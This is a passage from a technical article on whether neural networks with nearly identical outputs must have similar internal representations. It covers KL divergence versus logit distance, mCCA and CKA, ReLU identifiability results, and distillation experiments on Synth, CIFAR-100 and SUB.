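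To see why the KL divergence vanishes, take one input whose embedding has length $c$. Let $\gamma$ be the difference between its largest and second-largest cosines with the unembeddings in the first model. A logit is $c\rho$ times a cosine, so every label except the most likely one has a probability of at most $e^{-c\rho\gamma}$. The log-ratio of the two models' probabilities can grow, but only in proportion to $\rho$. The proof bounds it by $4c\rho$, so an unlikely label adds at most

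$$4c\rho \, e^{-c\rho\gamma}$$

to the KL divergence, and this tends to zero. The most likely label's probability tends to 1 in both models, so its log-ratio tends to zero too.

This argument deals with one input at a time and does not by itself cover the average over inputs. Suppose model D's embeddings covered the whole circle evenly instead of sitting at four points. Some inputs would then lie almost halfway between two labels. The share of such inputs shrinks like $1/\rho$, but the KL divergence on each of them grows like $\rho$, so the average would not vanish. Nielsen and colleagues move from single inputs to the average without ruling this out. Their conclusion that such pairs of models exist still holds, because one can keep all the embeddings a fixed distance away from any tie between two labels, as in the four-label example.

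Nielsen and colleagues prove that no continuous function, and therefore no linear one, maps the first model's embeddings to the second's. In the first model, they place two groups of inputs on either side of a boundary between two labels, with embeddings that approach the same point. In the second model, they rotate one group's embeddings by 90 degrees and leave the other's unchanged. A function from the first model's embeddings to the second's would have to send neighbouring points to places far apart, which a continuous function cannot do.

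They also simulated such pairs in two dimensions, with evenly spaced unembeddings. In the table, their results stand next to the values for models D and E:

| ρ | KL, simulated pair | mCCA, simulated pair | KL, models D and E | mCCA, models D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 0.129 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 0.0011 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 | 0.00007 | 0.5 |
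| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.000005 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0000003 | 0.5 |

In the simulation, the KL divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude while mCCA stays near 0.001, so the two sets of embeddings have essentially no linear relation. Models D and E can't reach such a low score, because any reordering of four evenly spaced labels gives an mCCA of either 1 or 0.5. Five labels are enough to give an mCCA of exactly 0. This happens when one model places the labels at multiples of 72 degrees, the other doubles every angle, and the embeddings in each model point at their labels. Joining the labels in order then draws a pentagon in the first model and a five-pointed star in the second. At $\rho = 18$, the KL divergence between these models is about 0.00016.

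### Why the difference hardly registers

At $\rho = 10$, model D gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.000045 of being a dog and about 0.000000002 of being a car. Model E swaps these two probabilities, so the models differ by a factor of 22,000 on both labels. The KL divergence is still small because it multiplies the log of that factor, which is 10, by a probability of 0.000045 for dog and almost zero for car.

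The embeddings depend on the same log-probabilities, but without these weights. In the proof of linear identifiability, we recovered $f(x)$ from the log-probabilities of $m$ labels relative to a pivot, and a label with a probability of one in a billion worked as well as any other. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) explain that changes to events of near-zero probability can greatly alter a representation's geometry while barely increasing the KL divergence. The logit distance gives all labels equal weight, and here it behaves in the opposite way to the KL divergence. Between models D and E it is $\sqrt{2}\,\rho$, so it grows from 4.2 at $\rho = 3$ to 14.1 at $\rho = 10$.

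Most other common ways of comparing probabilities fail on the same example. As $\rho$ grows, both models approach the same output, with probability 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. Any distance that varies continuously with the probabilities, including where some are zero, therefore approaches zero. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities, is one such distance. To rule out this example, an output distance must stay sensitive to ratios between probabilities even when the probabilities are tiny.

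The example also shows why the earlier argument that some $\delta$ exists needs bounded weights, since here $\rho$ can grow without limit. If we cap $\rho$ at 20, some positive $\delta$ exists. But models D and E at $\rho = 20$ have a KL divergence of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$, so $\delta$ must be smaller than that to exclude them. Setting a minimum probability for every label has much the same effect as capping $\rho$.

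### Two nearly optimal models

People who compare trained networks usually fit each one to data separately, rather than training one to match the other. Nielsen and colleagues therefore add a corollary about the cross-entropy loss. If every input in a dataset has a single correct label, two models can both have losses arbitrarily close to zero and still have embeddings that are not linearly related.

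The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so it doesn't matter how a model divides the remaining probability. Models D and E have the same loss, $2\log(1 + e^{-\rho})$, which is 0.097 at $\rho = 3$ and 0.00009 at $\rho = 10$. Lengthening the unembeddings always lowers this loss and, once $\rho$ is above about 2, also lowers the KL divergence between the two models, but it never brings their embeddings closer to a linear relation.

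The assumption of a single correct label suits image classification better than text, where many sentences have several reasonable continuations. A language model with a near-optimal loss must get the relative probabilities of common continuations about right, which partly constrains its embeddings. But Nielsen and colleagues note that often only a few next tokens are plausible, so most of a large vocabulary still has negligible probability in any given context.

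A proof that such models exist doesn't show that training produces them. To check whether it does, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten classifiers, differing only in their random seed, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each classifier used a ResNet18, a common image network, to compute two-dimensional embeddings, which one can plot directly.

In every classifier, pictures with the same label formed a cluster. Some clusters were neighbours in all ten classifiers, such as cats and dogs, or automobiles and trucks. The arrangement of other clusters varied. For example, airplanes and birds were neighbours in five classifiers, but frogs lay between them in four others. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that pictures of cats and dogs are so alike that separating their clusters would hurt performance, whereas the clusters for other labels could be placed in several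 equally good positions.

One pair of classifiers has test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mCCA between their embeddings is only 0.55. The truck cluster lies between the automobiles and the ships in one classifier, and between the automobiles and the horses in the other. The permuted clusters look much like the construction in the proof.

This pair is good evidence that similar performance does not ensure similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues describe the two distributions as close in KL, but the classifiers' outputs are not nearly equal. The KL divergence between them is 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, which is more than the simulated pair had at $\rho = 3$. A label drawn from one classifier's distribution is, on a geometric average, about a third as likely under the other. Two models can differ this much and still have the same average loss, for instance by making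 mistakes on different pictures. The classifiers are also not close to optimal. A loss of 1.19 corresponds to a typical probability of about 30% for the correct label, compared with 10% (a loss of 2.30) for guessing uniformly among ten classes.

The two-dimensional embeddings also make permutations unusually easy to find, because clusters arranged around a circle have only two neighbours each. The team repeated the training with three and five dimensions, again with ten seeds each, and for pairs of models compared the difference in test loss with mCCA. Some pairs with a small difference in loss had fairly dissimilar embeddings, and some with a larger difference had more similar ones.

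### Unlikely inputs

A small KL divergence can also hide differences on unlikely inputs. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) study this problem in language models in *Position*. They call a property of a distribution $p$ $\varepsilon$-non-identifiable if some other distribution $q$ lacks the property even though $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \le \varepsilon$. Their example is in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, after seeing "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American", a model might complete the next name with a nationality.

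The construction starts from a simplified model of text in which in-context learning provably occurs once a prompt contains enough examples. A second distribution is identical except after prompts with exactly $n$ examples. There, it moves the probabilities of the best and second-best answers to about their average but leaves the second-best slightly higher, so it gives the wrong answer after every such prompt. Long, regularly structured prompts are very rare in the simplified text, and the total probability of these prompts is at most $a^n$ for some number $a$ below 1. The KL divergence is therefore at most about $\log 2 \cdot a^n$, which falls below any $\varepsilon > 0$ once $n$ is large enough.

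Nielsen and colleagues describe their own theorem as a case of $\varepsilon$-non-identifiability for representations. But their construction and that of Reizinger and colleagues keep the KL divergence small in different ways. Models D and E disagree on every input, but about labels that are unlikely for that input. The two distributions of Reizinger and colleagues disagree about the most likely label, but only on very rare inputs. Giving all labels equal weight would deal with the first kind of disagreement but not necessarily the second, because the output distance would still be an average over inputs. The result of Reizinger and colleagues shows that a small KL divergence doesn't even guarantee similar behaviour on rare prompts. It is not directly about representations, because in-context learning is a property of a model's outputs.

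The training loss does not constrain what a model does with a prompt that has probability zero. Reizinger and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. They gave the models prompts that break this pattern, such as "abaa", and checked whether the completed string still had equal numbers of a's and b's. With ordinary training, the numbers were equal 44% of the time on average. Extra training on bad completions of such prompts lowered the rate to 0%, and extra training on good completions raised it to 83%. The validation losses were 0.0215, 0.0223 and 0.0199 respectively, so it was almost impossible to tell from the loss which models would follow the rule.

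The loss doesn't reward the ordinary models for balancing these strings, so Reizinger and colleagues attribute the models' 44% to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others with the same loss. They explain in the same way why real language models can learn in context even though a small KL divergence doesn't ensure it. Inductive bias might also lead separately trained networks to similar representations, but guaranteeing this would require facts about training as well as the KL divergence between the outputs.

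## How much freedom the outputs leave to hidden layers

Linear identifiability covers only the last layer, where the step to the logits is linear. A network can be written as $F \circ h$, where $h(x)$ is the representation at some hidden layer and $F$ is all the later layers. If a second network $F' \circ h'$ has the same outputs, then $F(h(x)) = F'(h'(x))$ for every input. The last-layer proof solved an equation of this form by inverting a matrix, but here $F$ is usually nonlinear. If $F$ always sends different activations to different outputs, $h(x)$ is still a function of $h'(x)$, but it can be a strongly nonlinear one. If $F$ sends many activations to the same output, $h(x)$ may not be a function of $h'(x)$ at all.

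Later layers can thus undo what an earlier layer does, or ignore it.

### Absorbed maps and unread units

Undoing is easiest when one weight matrix directly follows another. The second can then absorb any invertible matrix $Q$, as the unembeddings did at the last layer:

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x.$$

With a nonlinear step between the layers, most choices of $Q$ change the output. A common nonlinear step is ReLU, $[z]_+ = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Since $[\lambda z]_+ = \lambda [z]_+$ for positive $\lambda$, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 still leaves the output unchanged. Reordering the neurons also leaves it unchanged.

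Rescaling alone can lower CKA sharply. Suppose a hidden layer has 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. If we multiply one neuron's activation by a very large number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the outputs don't change. But the CKA between the old layer and the new one falls towards 0.1, while the mCCA stays at 1.

mCCA can also be low for networks with identical outputs when some hidden neurons have no effect on later layers. Suppose two networks with identical outputs share 100 hidden neurons, and each has 900 more whose outgoing weights are all zero. The incoming weights of these extra neurons can be anything without changing the outputs. If the extra neurons are uncorrelated across the networks and with the shared 100, there are 100 canonical correlations of 1 and 900 of 0, so mCCA is 0.1. A linear probe might find an object's colour in one network's extra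 neurons and fail on the other network.

The diversity condition rules out unread coordinates at the last layer, but standard architectures don't impose a similar condition on hidden layers. The two networks with 1,000 neurons also have identical last-layer embeddings and unembeddings, so $d_{\text{rep}}$ between them is zero. Therefore, no guarantee about the last layer can bound the difference between their hidden layers.

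### Every solution of a linear network

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe work out exactly how far this freedom extends in a small case. Their network is $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$, with hidden representation $W_1 x$, and it has to minimise the mean squared error on a training set. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the weights that achieve the lowest possible error are exactly those that satisfy

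$$W_2 W_1 \Sigma_{xx} = \Sigma_{yx},$$

where $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the covariance of the inputs and $\Sigma_{yx}$ the covariance between targets and inputs. This equation constrains only the product of the two weight matrices, and only along directions that occur in the training inputs.

Braun and colleagues divide these solutions into families according to what else they minimise. Let $X$ be the matrix of training inputs. All four families give the same outputs on these inputs, but they differ in how far they determine the Gram matrix of the hidden layer, which CKA also uses:

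| Family | What it minimises besides the error | Hidden Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2 W_1\rVert_F^2$ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | $\lVert W_1 X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Unique |

In the general and least-squares families, the hidden activations have the form

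$$H = Q\sqrt{S}\,V^\top X + \Gamma P X.$$

The matrices $S$ and $V$ come from the best linear map for the task, and $P$ projects onto input directions that vary in the data but are irrelevant to the task. The matrix $Q$ can be any matrix with linearly independent columns, so it acts as an absorbed map. The matrix $\Gamma$ can also be chosen almost freely, and it adds irrelevant information to the hidden layer that $W_2$ then ignores or cancels.

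To illustrate this, the team used 16 items, such as a pea, each with a random input vector. The targets list the categories each item belongs to, such as "alive" or "plant". The team found weights that solve the task perfectly and make the items' hidden activations together form the shape of an elephant. In solutions with minimum representation norm, however, items closer in the category hierarchy always have more similar activations.

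Braun and colleagues also varied the weights at random within each family. Among least-squares solutions, the correlation between two networks' pairwise similarities fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. The correlation stayed constant within either minimum-norm family. But networks from the two minimum-norm families did not fully match each other, even when they computed the same function.

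They then used linear regression to try to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. Success depended mainly on which families the networks came from, and least-squares solutions predicted well even when the two networks computed different functions. The simulation's small size explains much of this. With four training inputs and 16 hidden neurons, a least-squares solution can have enough independent directions to fit any other set of activations, the problem Kornblith and colleagues raised about small samples.

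Nonlinear networks have similar freedom. The team trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then adjusted its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image, which is a weak constraint because the probabilities could still change. But the team also changed the pairwise similarities substantially while preserving the outputs exactly, by rescaling neurons, adding neurons that don't affect the output, duplicating neurons while halving their outgoing weights, and changing weights along input directions absent from the data.

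### Noise in the weights removes much of the freedom

Braun and colleagues examine several possible reasons why trained networks so often have representations that reflect their task, even though almost any representation would do. Good performance on new data doesn't explain it, because that performance depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. Robustness to input noise doesn't explain it either, because noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$ to the expected loss, which also depends only on the product.

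Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise and $N$ training examples, the expected loss is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2N}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\right),$$

which is the quantity that minimum representation norm solutions minimise. Errors in $W_2$ do more damage when they multiply large activations, and errors in $W_1$ do more damage when large outgoing weights amplify them. Consider a neuron with activation $a$ and outgoing weight $w$. It contributes $aw$ to the output and $a^2 + w^2$ to the penalty, so for a fixed contribution the best choice is $a = w$. This removes the freedom to rescale. An unread neuron has $w = 0$ and still costs $a^2$, so the best choice is to silence it. Only rotations and reflections of the hidden layer remain.

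By the paper's formulas, the hidden Gram matrix of a minimum representation norm solution on the training inputs is the square root of the Gram matrix of the outputs. The square root varies continuously with the matrix, so among these solutions a small change in the outputs produces only a small change in the hidden similarities. The epsilon-delta claim therefore holds for some hidden layers, but only in linear networks that are exact minimum representation norm solutions.

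In the MNIST networks, weight noise raised the test error faster after the team rescaled neurons, duplicated them, or added neurons whose outputs went unused. Duplication had a smaller effect than the other two changes because the noise in the copies partly averages out. These simulations agree with the linear theory, but they test only a few ways of changing a representation. Braun and colleagues regard robustness to weight noise as a bias that training may or may not have, rather than a general reason to expect networks with similar outputs to have similar representations.

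### When a ReLU network's function fixes its weights

Two papers from May 2026 study exact uniqueness in ReLU networks. They call a network's weights and biases identifiable if every network of the same shape that computes the same function has the same ones, up to reordering neurons and rescaling them by positive factors. Any two such networks then also have the same representations up to reordering and rescaling, so their mCCA is 1 at every layer.

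Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that identifiable weights exist for every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two. These weights fill an open set, so they remain identifiable after any sufficiently small change.

The proof recovers the network's weights from the shape of the function it computes. A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space, and the regions meet at creases, where neurons switch on or off. A neuron in the first hidden layer makes a straight crease. A later neuron's crease bends where it crosses the crease of an earlier neuron, so the bends show which neuron belongs to the earlier layer. If every crease is visible in the output, and the creases of neurons in adjacent layers cross, one can recover the weights layer by layer. Grillo and Montúfar construct weights that meet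 both requirements in every architecture the theorem covers.

"Most" in their title refers to architectures, not weights. They also prove that many of the same architectures have open sets of weights that are not identifiable, even though no smaller network could compute the same function. Their construction needs at least two hidden layers and at least four neurons in the last of them. Two of those neurons are active for every input, so they make no crease and act linearly. One can then mix their outputs with any $2 \times 2$ matrix close to the identity and undo this in the next layer, just as in a linear network. How much of the weight space is identifiable is still an open question for most architectures.

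Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, answer it for networks with two hidden layers of which the first is no wider than the input. Leaving aside a negligible set of exceptional weights, identifiability fails exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- A neuron in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is never active.
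- A neuron in the second hidden layer has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always active.
- One neuron in the first hidden layer has positive weights to the whole second layer, whose other incoming weights and biases are all negative.

When a single neuron excites the whole second layer in this way, its activations can change nonlinearly without affecting the outputs. Suppose its activation is $[z]_+$, and a second-layer neuron receives it with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. The second neuron can respond only when $z$ exceeds 1, so we can change the first activation to $[z+5]_+$ and the second neuron's bias to −6 without changing the output. No linear map, even with a shift, takes $[z]_+$ to $[z+5]_+$. If $z$ has a standard normal distribution, their correlation is about 0.86. So mCCA can show a difference between two networks with identical outputs even when later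 layers use every neuron.

Since only signs matter, we can estimate how common identifiable weights are. If the first hidden layer has 10 neurons, each neuron in the second layer has 10 incoming weights and a bias, and the chance that 11 random values all have the same sign is 1 in 1,024. About 99% of the weight space is therefore identifiable with 10 neurons in the second layer, but about 38% with 1,000. These shares may not hold for trained networks, whose weights are not random draws. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that a deeper network can fail to be identifiable even when each pair of consecutive layers is.

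Both papers assume that two networks agree on every possible input, including inputs unlike any in the data. They also assume exact agreement.

### Unique weights without stability

Uniqueness for exactly equal functions does not carry over to nearly equal ones. Consider two networks with inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons each:

$$f(x) = [x_1]_+ + \tfrac{1}{k}[x_2]_+, \qquad f'(x) = [x_1]_+ + \tfrac{1}{k}[x_3]_+.$$

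For every $k$, both networks have identifiable weights, and their outputs differ by at most $1/k$. Their hidden layers share one neuron. If the inputs are independent, the two remaining neurons, one in each network, are uncorrelated, so mCCA is 0.5 however large $k$ is. With 99 such unshared neurons in each network instead of one, mCCA would be 0.01. Similar outputs leave a neuron that only slightly affects later layers almost as free as one that doesn't affect them at all.

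Older work studied this gap in terms of weights. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, introduced the term inverse stability for the property that nearly equal functions have nearly equal weights, and proved that it fails for every activation function in practical use. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation*, define it as follows. For any network with weights $\Gamma$ and any other function $g$ that the class can express, there must be weights $\Phi$ that compute $g$ and satisfy

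$$\lVert \Phi - \Gamma \rVert_\infty \le s\,\lVert g - f_\Gamma \rVert^{\alpha},$$

with the same positive constants $s$ and $\alpha$ for every such pair. The definition lets us pick the best $\Phi$, so reordering or rescaling neurons can't by itself cause a failure.

Their first counterexample, adapted from Petersen and colleagues, has two hidden neurons and two inputs between −1 and 1:

$$g_k(x) = k\,[k x_1]_+ - k\,\big[k x_1 - x_2/k^2\big]_+ .$$

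The two terms almost cancel, so $g_k$ never exceeds $1/k$ in size. But its slope is $k^2$ in a thin wedge near $x_1 = 0$, so any network with two hidden neurons that computes it must have a weight of at least $k$. At $k = 100$, the output stays within 0.01 of the output of a network whose weights are all zero, yet some weight is at least 100.

This counterexample disappears if we require the slopes of the two functions to be close as well, but others remain. For instance, if a network uses both of its hidden neurons for the same input direction, it can't gain a weak response to a new direction unless the weights of one neuron change a lot.

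Berner and colleagues then exclude the known causes of failure. They consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, in which each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are equally large, no two neurons have the same direction, and a condition on signs rules out opposite directions. For these networks they prove inverse stability with $s = 4$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, measuring the difference between functions by the largest difference in slope. If the slopes differ by at most 0.0001, the weights can be matched to within 0.04. They leave the question open for deeper networks, partly because ReLU layers discard information from earlier layers.

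But a small distance between weights doesn't guarantee a small distance between representations. In the example of $f$ and $f'$, we can set both the incoming and the outgoing weight of each faint neuron to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The weights of the two networks then differ by at most $1/\sqrt{k}$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows, while mCCA stays at 0.5. CKA tends to 1, reaching 0.9999 at $k = 100$. Conversely, rescaling a neuron by a factor of 1,000 changes the weights greatly without changing mCCA. So even with a stability theorem for the weights of deep networks, whether their representations are similar would still depend on how we measure similarity.

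### What training and evolution produce

Most of these examples are constructed, and training might not produce them. In *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*, Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024) show that when linear networks all learn the same task, their hidden similarities can match or differ depending on the size of the initial random weights. Wide networks that learn different tasks can look dissimilar if they start from small weights and similar if they start from large ones, because with large initial weights the hidden layer need not adapt to the task. In small nonlinear networks trained on XOR, a simple logical function, similarity also depended on the initial scale and the width, but did not consistently rise or fall with either.

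Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give a visual example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Their networks take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so each network draws a single picture. Every hidden neuron also has a value at each pixel and can therefore be shown as a picture too. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The team used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

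For a picture of a skull, the evolved and trained networks have almost the same output, but the pictures formed by their hidden neurons' activations look very different. The evolved network builds the skull from orderly, mostly symmetric parts, and changing a single weight can open its mouth or make it wink. In the trained network, the hidden neurons' pictures are much less orderly, and changing a weight tends to distort the whole skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation because the network handles related parts of the picture separately and mixes unrelated ones together. They judge this mainly by inspecting the pictures, which doesn't establish whether a linear map could relate the two sets of hidden activations.

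## Checking that the distance tracks what a model represents

A small distance between two models is informative only if it means they represent roughly the same things. Representing the same things could mean that linear probes find the same concepts in both models, that both contain the same usable information about the input, or that both run the same algorithm. Each of these can be defined precisely, and two models can match under one definition but not another.

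### Concepts that a linear probe can read

In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues treat a concept as a function that gives each input $x$ a probability $p_h(c \mid x)$ for each of $C$ values, such as the possible colours of a bird's crest. A model linearly encodes the concept if some matrix $W$, with one column per value, and some vector $b$ satisfy

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W^\top f(x) + b) = p_h(\cdot \mid x)$$

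for every input. In other words, a linear probe on the embeddings recovers the concept's probabilities exactly. Suppose this holds for the first model, and let $f'$ be the embedding function of the second. The theorem is then

$$\min_{W',\, b'} \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_h(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(W'^\top f'(x) + b')\big) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \|A\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2 \; d_{\text{logit}}^2 .$$

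The left side is the loss of the best linear probe on the second model. Let $L$ be the matrix whose columns are the first model's unembeddings. These span the embedding space, so every column of $W$ is a weighted sum of unembeddings. The matrix $A$ contains the weights, so $W = LA$. The norm $\|A\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the largest factor by which $A$ stretches any vector.

The proof is short. Since $L^\top f(x)$ is the vector of logits $u(x)$,

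$$W^\top f(x) = A^\top L^\top f(x) = A^\top u(x),$$

so the probe's scores are a fixed combination of the label logits. We can apply the same combination to the second model's logits $u'(x)$ by choosing $W' = L'A$ and $b' = b$. The scores of the two probes then differ by at most $\|A\|_{\mathrm{op}}\,\|u(x) - u'(x)\|$. The KL divergence between two softmax outputs is at most half the squared distance between their scores, and averaging over inputs gives the theorem. Nothing in this argument requires the two embeddings to have the same dimension.

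Models D and E, with the labels cat, dog, car and truck, show how the theorem works. We set $\rho = 3$ and use a concept that gives cats and dogs an 88% probability of being an animal, and cars and trucks 12%. In model D, we add the logits of cat and dog, subtract those of car and truck, and divide by six. The result is 1 for cats and dogs and −1 for cars and trucks. If we use this number as the score for "animal" and its negative as the score for "vehicle", softmax gives exactly the concept's probabilities.

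Here $\|A\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2 = 2/9$, so any model within a logit distance of 0.5 of D has a probe for this concept with a loss of at most 0.028. Model E is at a logit distance of 4.2 from D, where the bound is 2. The best linear probe on model E outputs 50% whatever the embedding, with a loss of 0.33. As $\rho$ grows, the KL divergence between D and E tends to zero, but this loss stays the same. So does the bound, because $d_{\text{logit}}^2$ grows in proportion to $\rho^2$ while $\|A\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2$ falls in proportion to $1/\rho^2$.

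A probe that gives every value the same probability has a loss of at most $\log C$, so the theorem is informative only when its right side is smaller than $\log C$. $A$ is small for concepts computable from small multiples of the logits. It is large when a concept depends on a direction in which all the unembeddings are short, since the embeddings can then vary a lot along that direction with little effect on the outputs. Stretching the embeddings and undoing the stretch in the unembeddings doesn't change $A$.

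Real probes are rarely exact, but we can treat a probe's own predictions as the concept. The theorem then limits how much worse the best probe on the second model can be at reproducing the first probe's predictions, including its mistakes.

### What students keep after distillation

Nielsen and colleagues tested on three datasets whether the choice of output distance affects what a student learns from its teacher:

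- **Synth** has seven classes of points along interleaved spirals. Teachers and students are small networks with two-dimensional embeddings.
- **CIFAR-100** has photographs in 100 classes. The teachers are ResNet50 networks, the students are smaller ResNet18 networks, and the embeddings have 50 dimensions.
- **SUB** has about 38,000 generated images of birds from 33 species. Each image also has one of 33 attributes, such as a breast colour or a beak shape. The team trained the teachers on both species and attributes, so that their ten-dimensional embeddings would linearly encode both.

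The students learned from the teachers' outputs. KL students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher, and L2 students minimised the squared logit distance. L1 students minimised the sum of the absolute differences between logits, which makes training more stable. If no probability falls below a floor $\tau$, the squared logit distance is at most $2|\log \tau|$ times this L1 loss, so minimising one also limits the other. For each dataset, the team trained five teachers, and for each teacher five students of each kind. The table shows averages on test data:

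| Dataset | Student | Label accuracy | KL from teacher | Logit distance | mCCA | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | KL | 0.999 | 0.046 | 77 | 0.58 | – |
| Synth | L1 | 0.999 | 0.006 | 2.9 | 0.999 | – |
| Synth | L2 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 3.2 | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 0.48 | 1.29 | 23.5 | 0.52 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | L1 | 0.49 | 1.33 | 17.0 | 0.77 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 17.1 | 0.76 | – |
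| SUB | KL | 0.93 | 0.65 | 373 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| SUB | L1 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 34 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| SUB | L2 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 32 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

On SUB, the KL students identify the species slightly better than their teachers, whose accuracy is just over 91%. But a linear probe on the students' embeddings identifies the attribute only 6% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. The same kind of probe is right 92% of the time on the teachers, 75% on the L1 students and 72% on the L2 students.

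This is good evidence that the choice of training loss matters, but weaker evidence that a student can lose a concept while its KL divergence from the teacher is small, because the KL students on SUB are also about four times as far from their teachers in KL divergence as the other students are. The comparison is cleaner on CIFAR-100, where all three kinds of student have nearly the same KL divergence from the teacher, yet mCCA is 0.52 for the KL students and about 0.77 for the others. However, that KL divergence is about 1.3, which is far from small, and the CIFAR-100 experiment had no attributes to probe. On Synth, the KL students get fairly close to the teacher, with a KL divergence of 0.046, but their mCCA is still only 0.58.

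The logit distance also provably bounds the representational distance $d_{\text{rep}}$. This is the root mean squared error when the matrices from the proof of linear identifiability, one for each choice of labels, map the second model's embeddings to the first's. It is much larger for the KL students than for the others. On SUB, it is 3,100 for the KL students, 10 for the L1 students and 1.6 for the L2 students. On CIFAR-100, the values are 88, 4.6 and 0.66. For Synth, the paper gives two conflicting sets of values, but in both, the distance for the KL students is about 35 times that for the L1 students.

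Smaller differences in $d_{\text{rep}}$ are harder to interpret. On SUB, the L2 students have a much smaller $d_{\text{rep}}$ than the L1 students, but their attribute accuracy is slightly lower. On CIFAR-100, the two kinds of student have almost the same logit distance and mCCA, but their $d_{\text{rep}}$ differs by a factor of seven. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the L1 students' unembeddings may be nearly dependent in some directions, which makes $d_{\text{rep}}$ larger. The scale of the embeddings also affects $d_{\text{rep}}$, since doubling the first model's embeddings and halving its unembeddings doubles $d_{\text{rep}}$ without changing any output.

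Even at an mCCA of 0.99, accuracy on the attributes fell from 0.92 to 0.75. The theorem doesn't rule this out. With 33 possible attributes, guessing uniformly gives a loss of at most $\log 33 \approx 3.5$. At a logit distance of 34, the theorem guarantees a lower loss than that only if $\|A\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ is below about 0.08. At the KL students' distance of 373, the threshold is about 0.007. So the theorem gives a reason to expect logit matching to preserve more concepts, but it doesn't predict how many.

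Matching logits also takes more capacity. In another experiment on SUB, with one teacher and five runs per setting, the team varied the students' embedding dimension from two to ten. KL students reached the teacher's label accuracy with three dimensions, while logit-trained students needed at least six. Further dimensions considerably raised the attribute accuracy of the logit-trained students but barely changed that of the KL students. A student with very few dimensions may therefore be unable to both predict the right label and match the rest of the teacher's logits.

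Nielsen and colleagues caution that copying the teacher's logits for unlikely labels helps the student if those logits reflect useful structure, such as which birds look alike, but if they are mostly noise, the student copies the noise. The SUB teachers were explicitly trained on the attributes, so this experiment doesn't show how well concepts carry over to the student when the teacher learns them incidentally.

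The team did not test language models, although they easily meet the requirement of having more labels than dimensions. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, ran related experiments on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, starting from corrupted copies of a teacher. Restoring a copy's hidden activations to a CKA of about 0.99 with the teacher's at each layer left its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, at 100 to 10,000 times the teacher's. Matching the teacher's output distribution instead brought perplexity to within about 1% of the teacher's and top-token agreement to 98%, but did not improve the alignment of the hidden activations.

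The first result shows that CKA can be near 1 even when small but important directions differ. The second shows that models can have close outputs without having hidden layers that are close in CKA. It doesn't show that linear probes would fail on the repaired model, because CKA also falls when one model only stretches the other's activations.

### Information that a reader can use

Testing concepts one at a time doesn't show what else a representation contains. Comparing the total information in two representations instead ignores how hard that information is to extract. For example, an encrypted picture of a cat contains everything the original does, but no practical classifier could recognise the cat in it.

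Almudévar and Ortega therefore count only the information that a chosen family of predictors can use. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be such a family, for instance all linear classifiers. Let $\ell_Z$ be the lowest cross-entropy loss that any member reaches when predicting $Y$ from the representation $Z$, and let $\ell_0$ be the lowest that any member reaches without any input. The usable information is the difference:

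$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = \ell_0 - \ell_Z .$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is the ordinary mutual information between $Z$ and $Y$.

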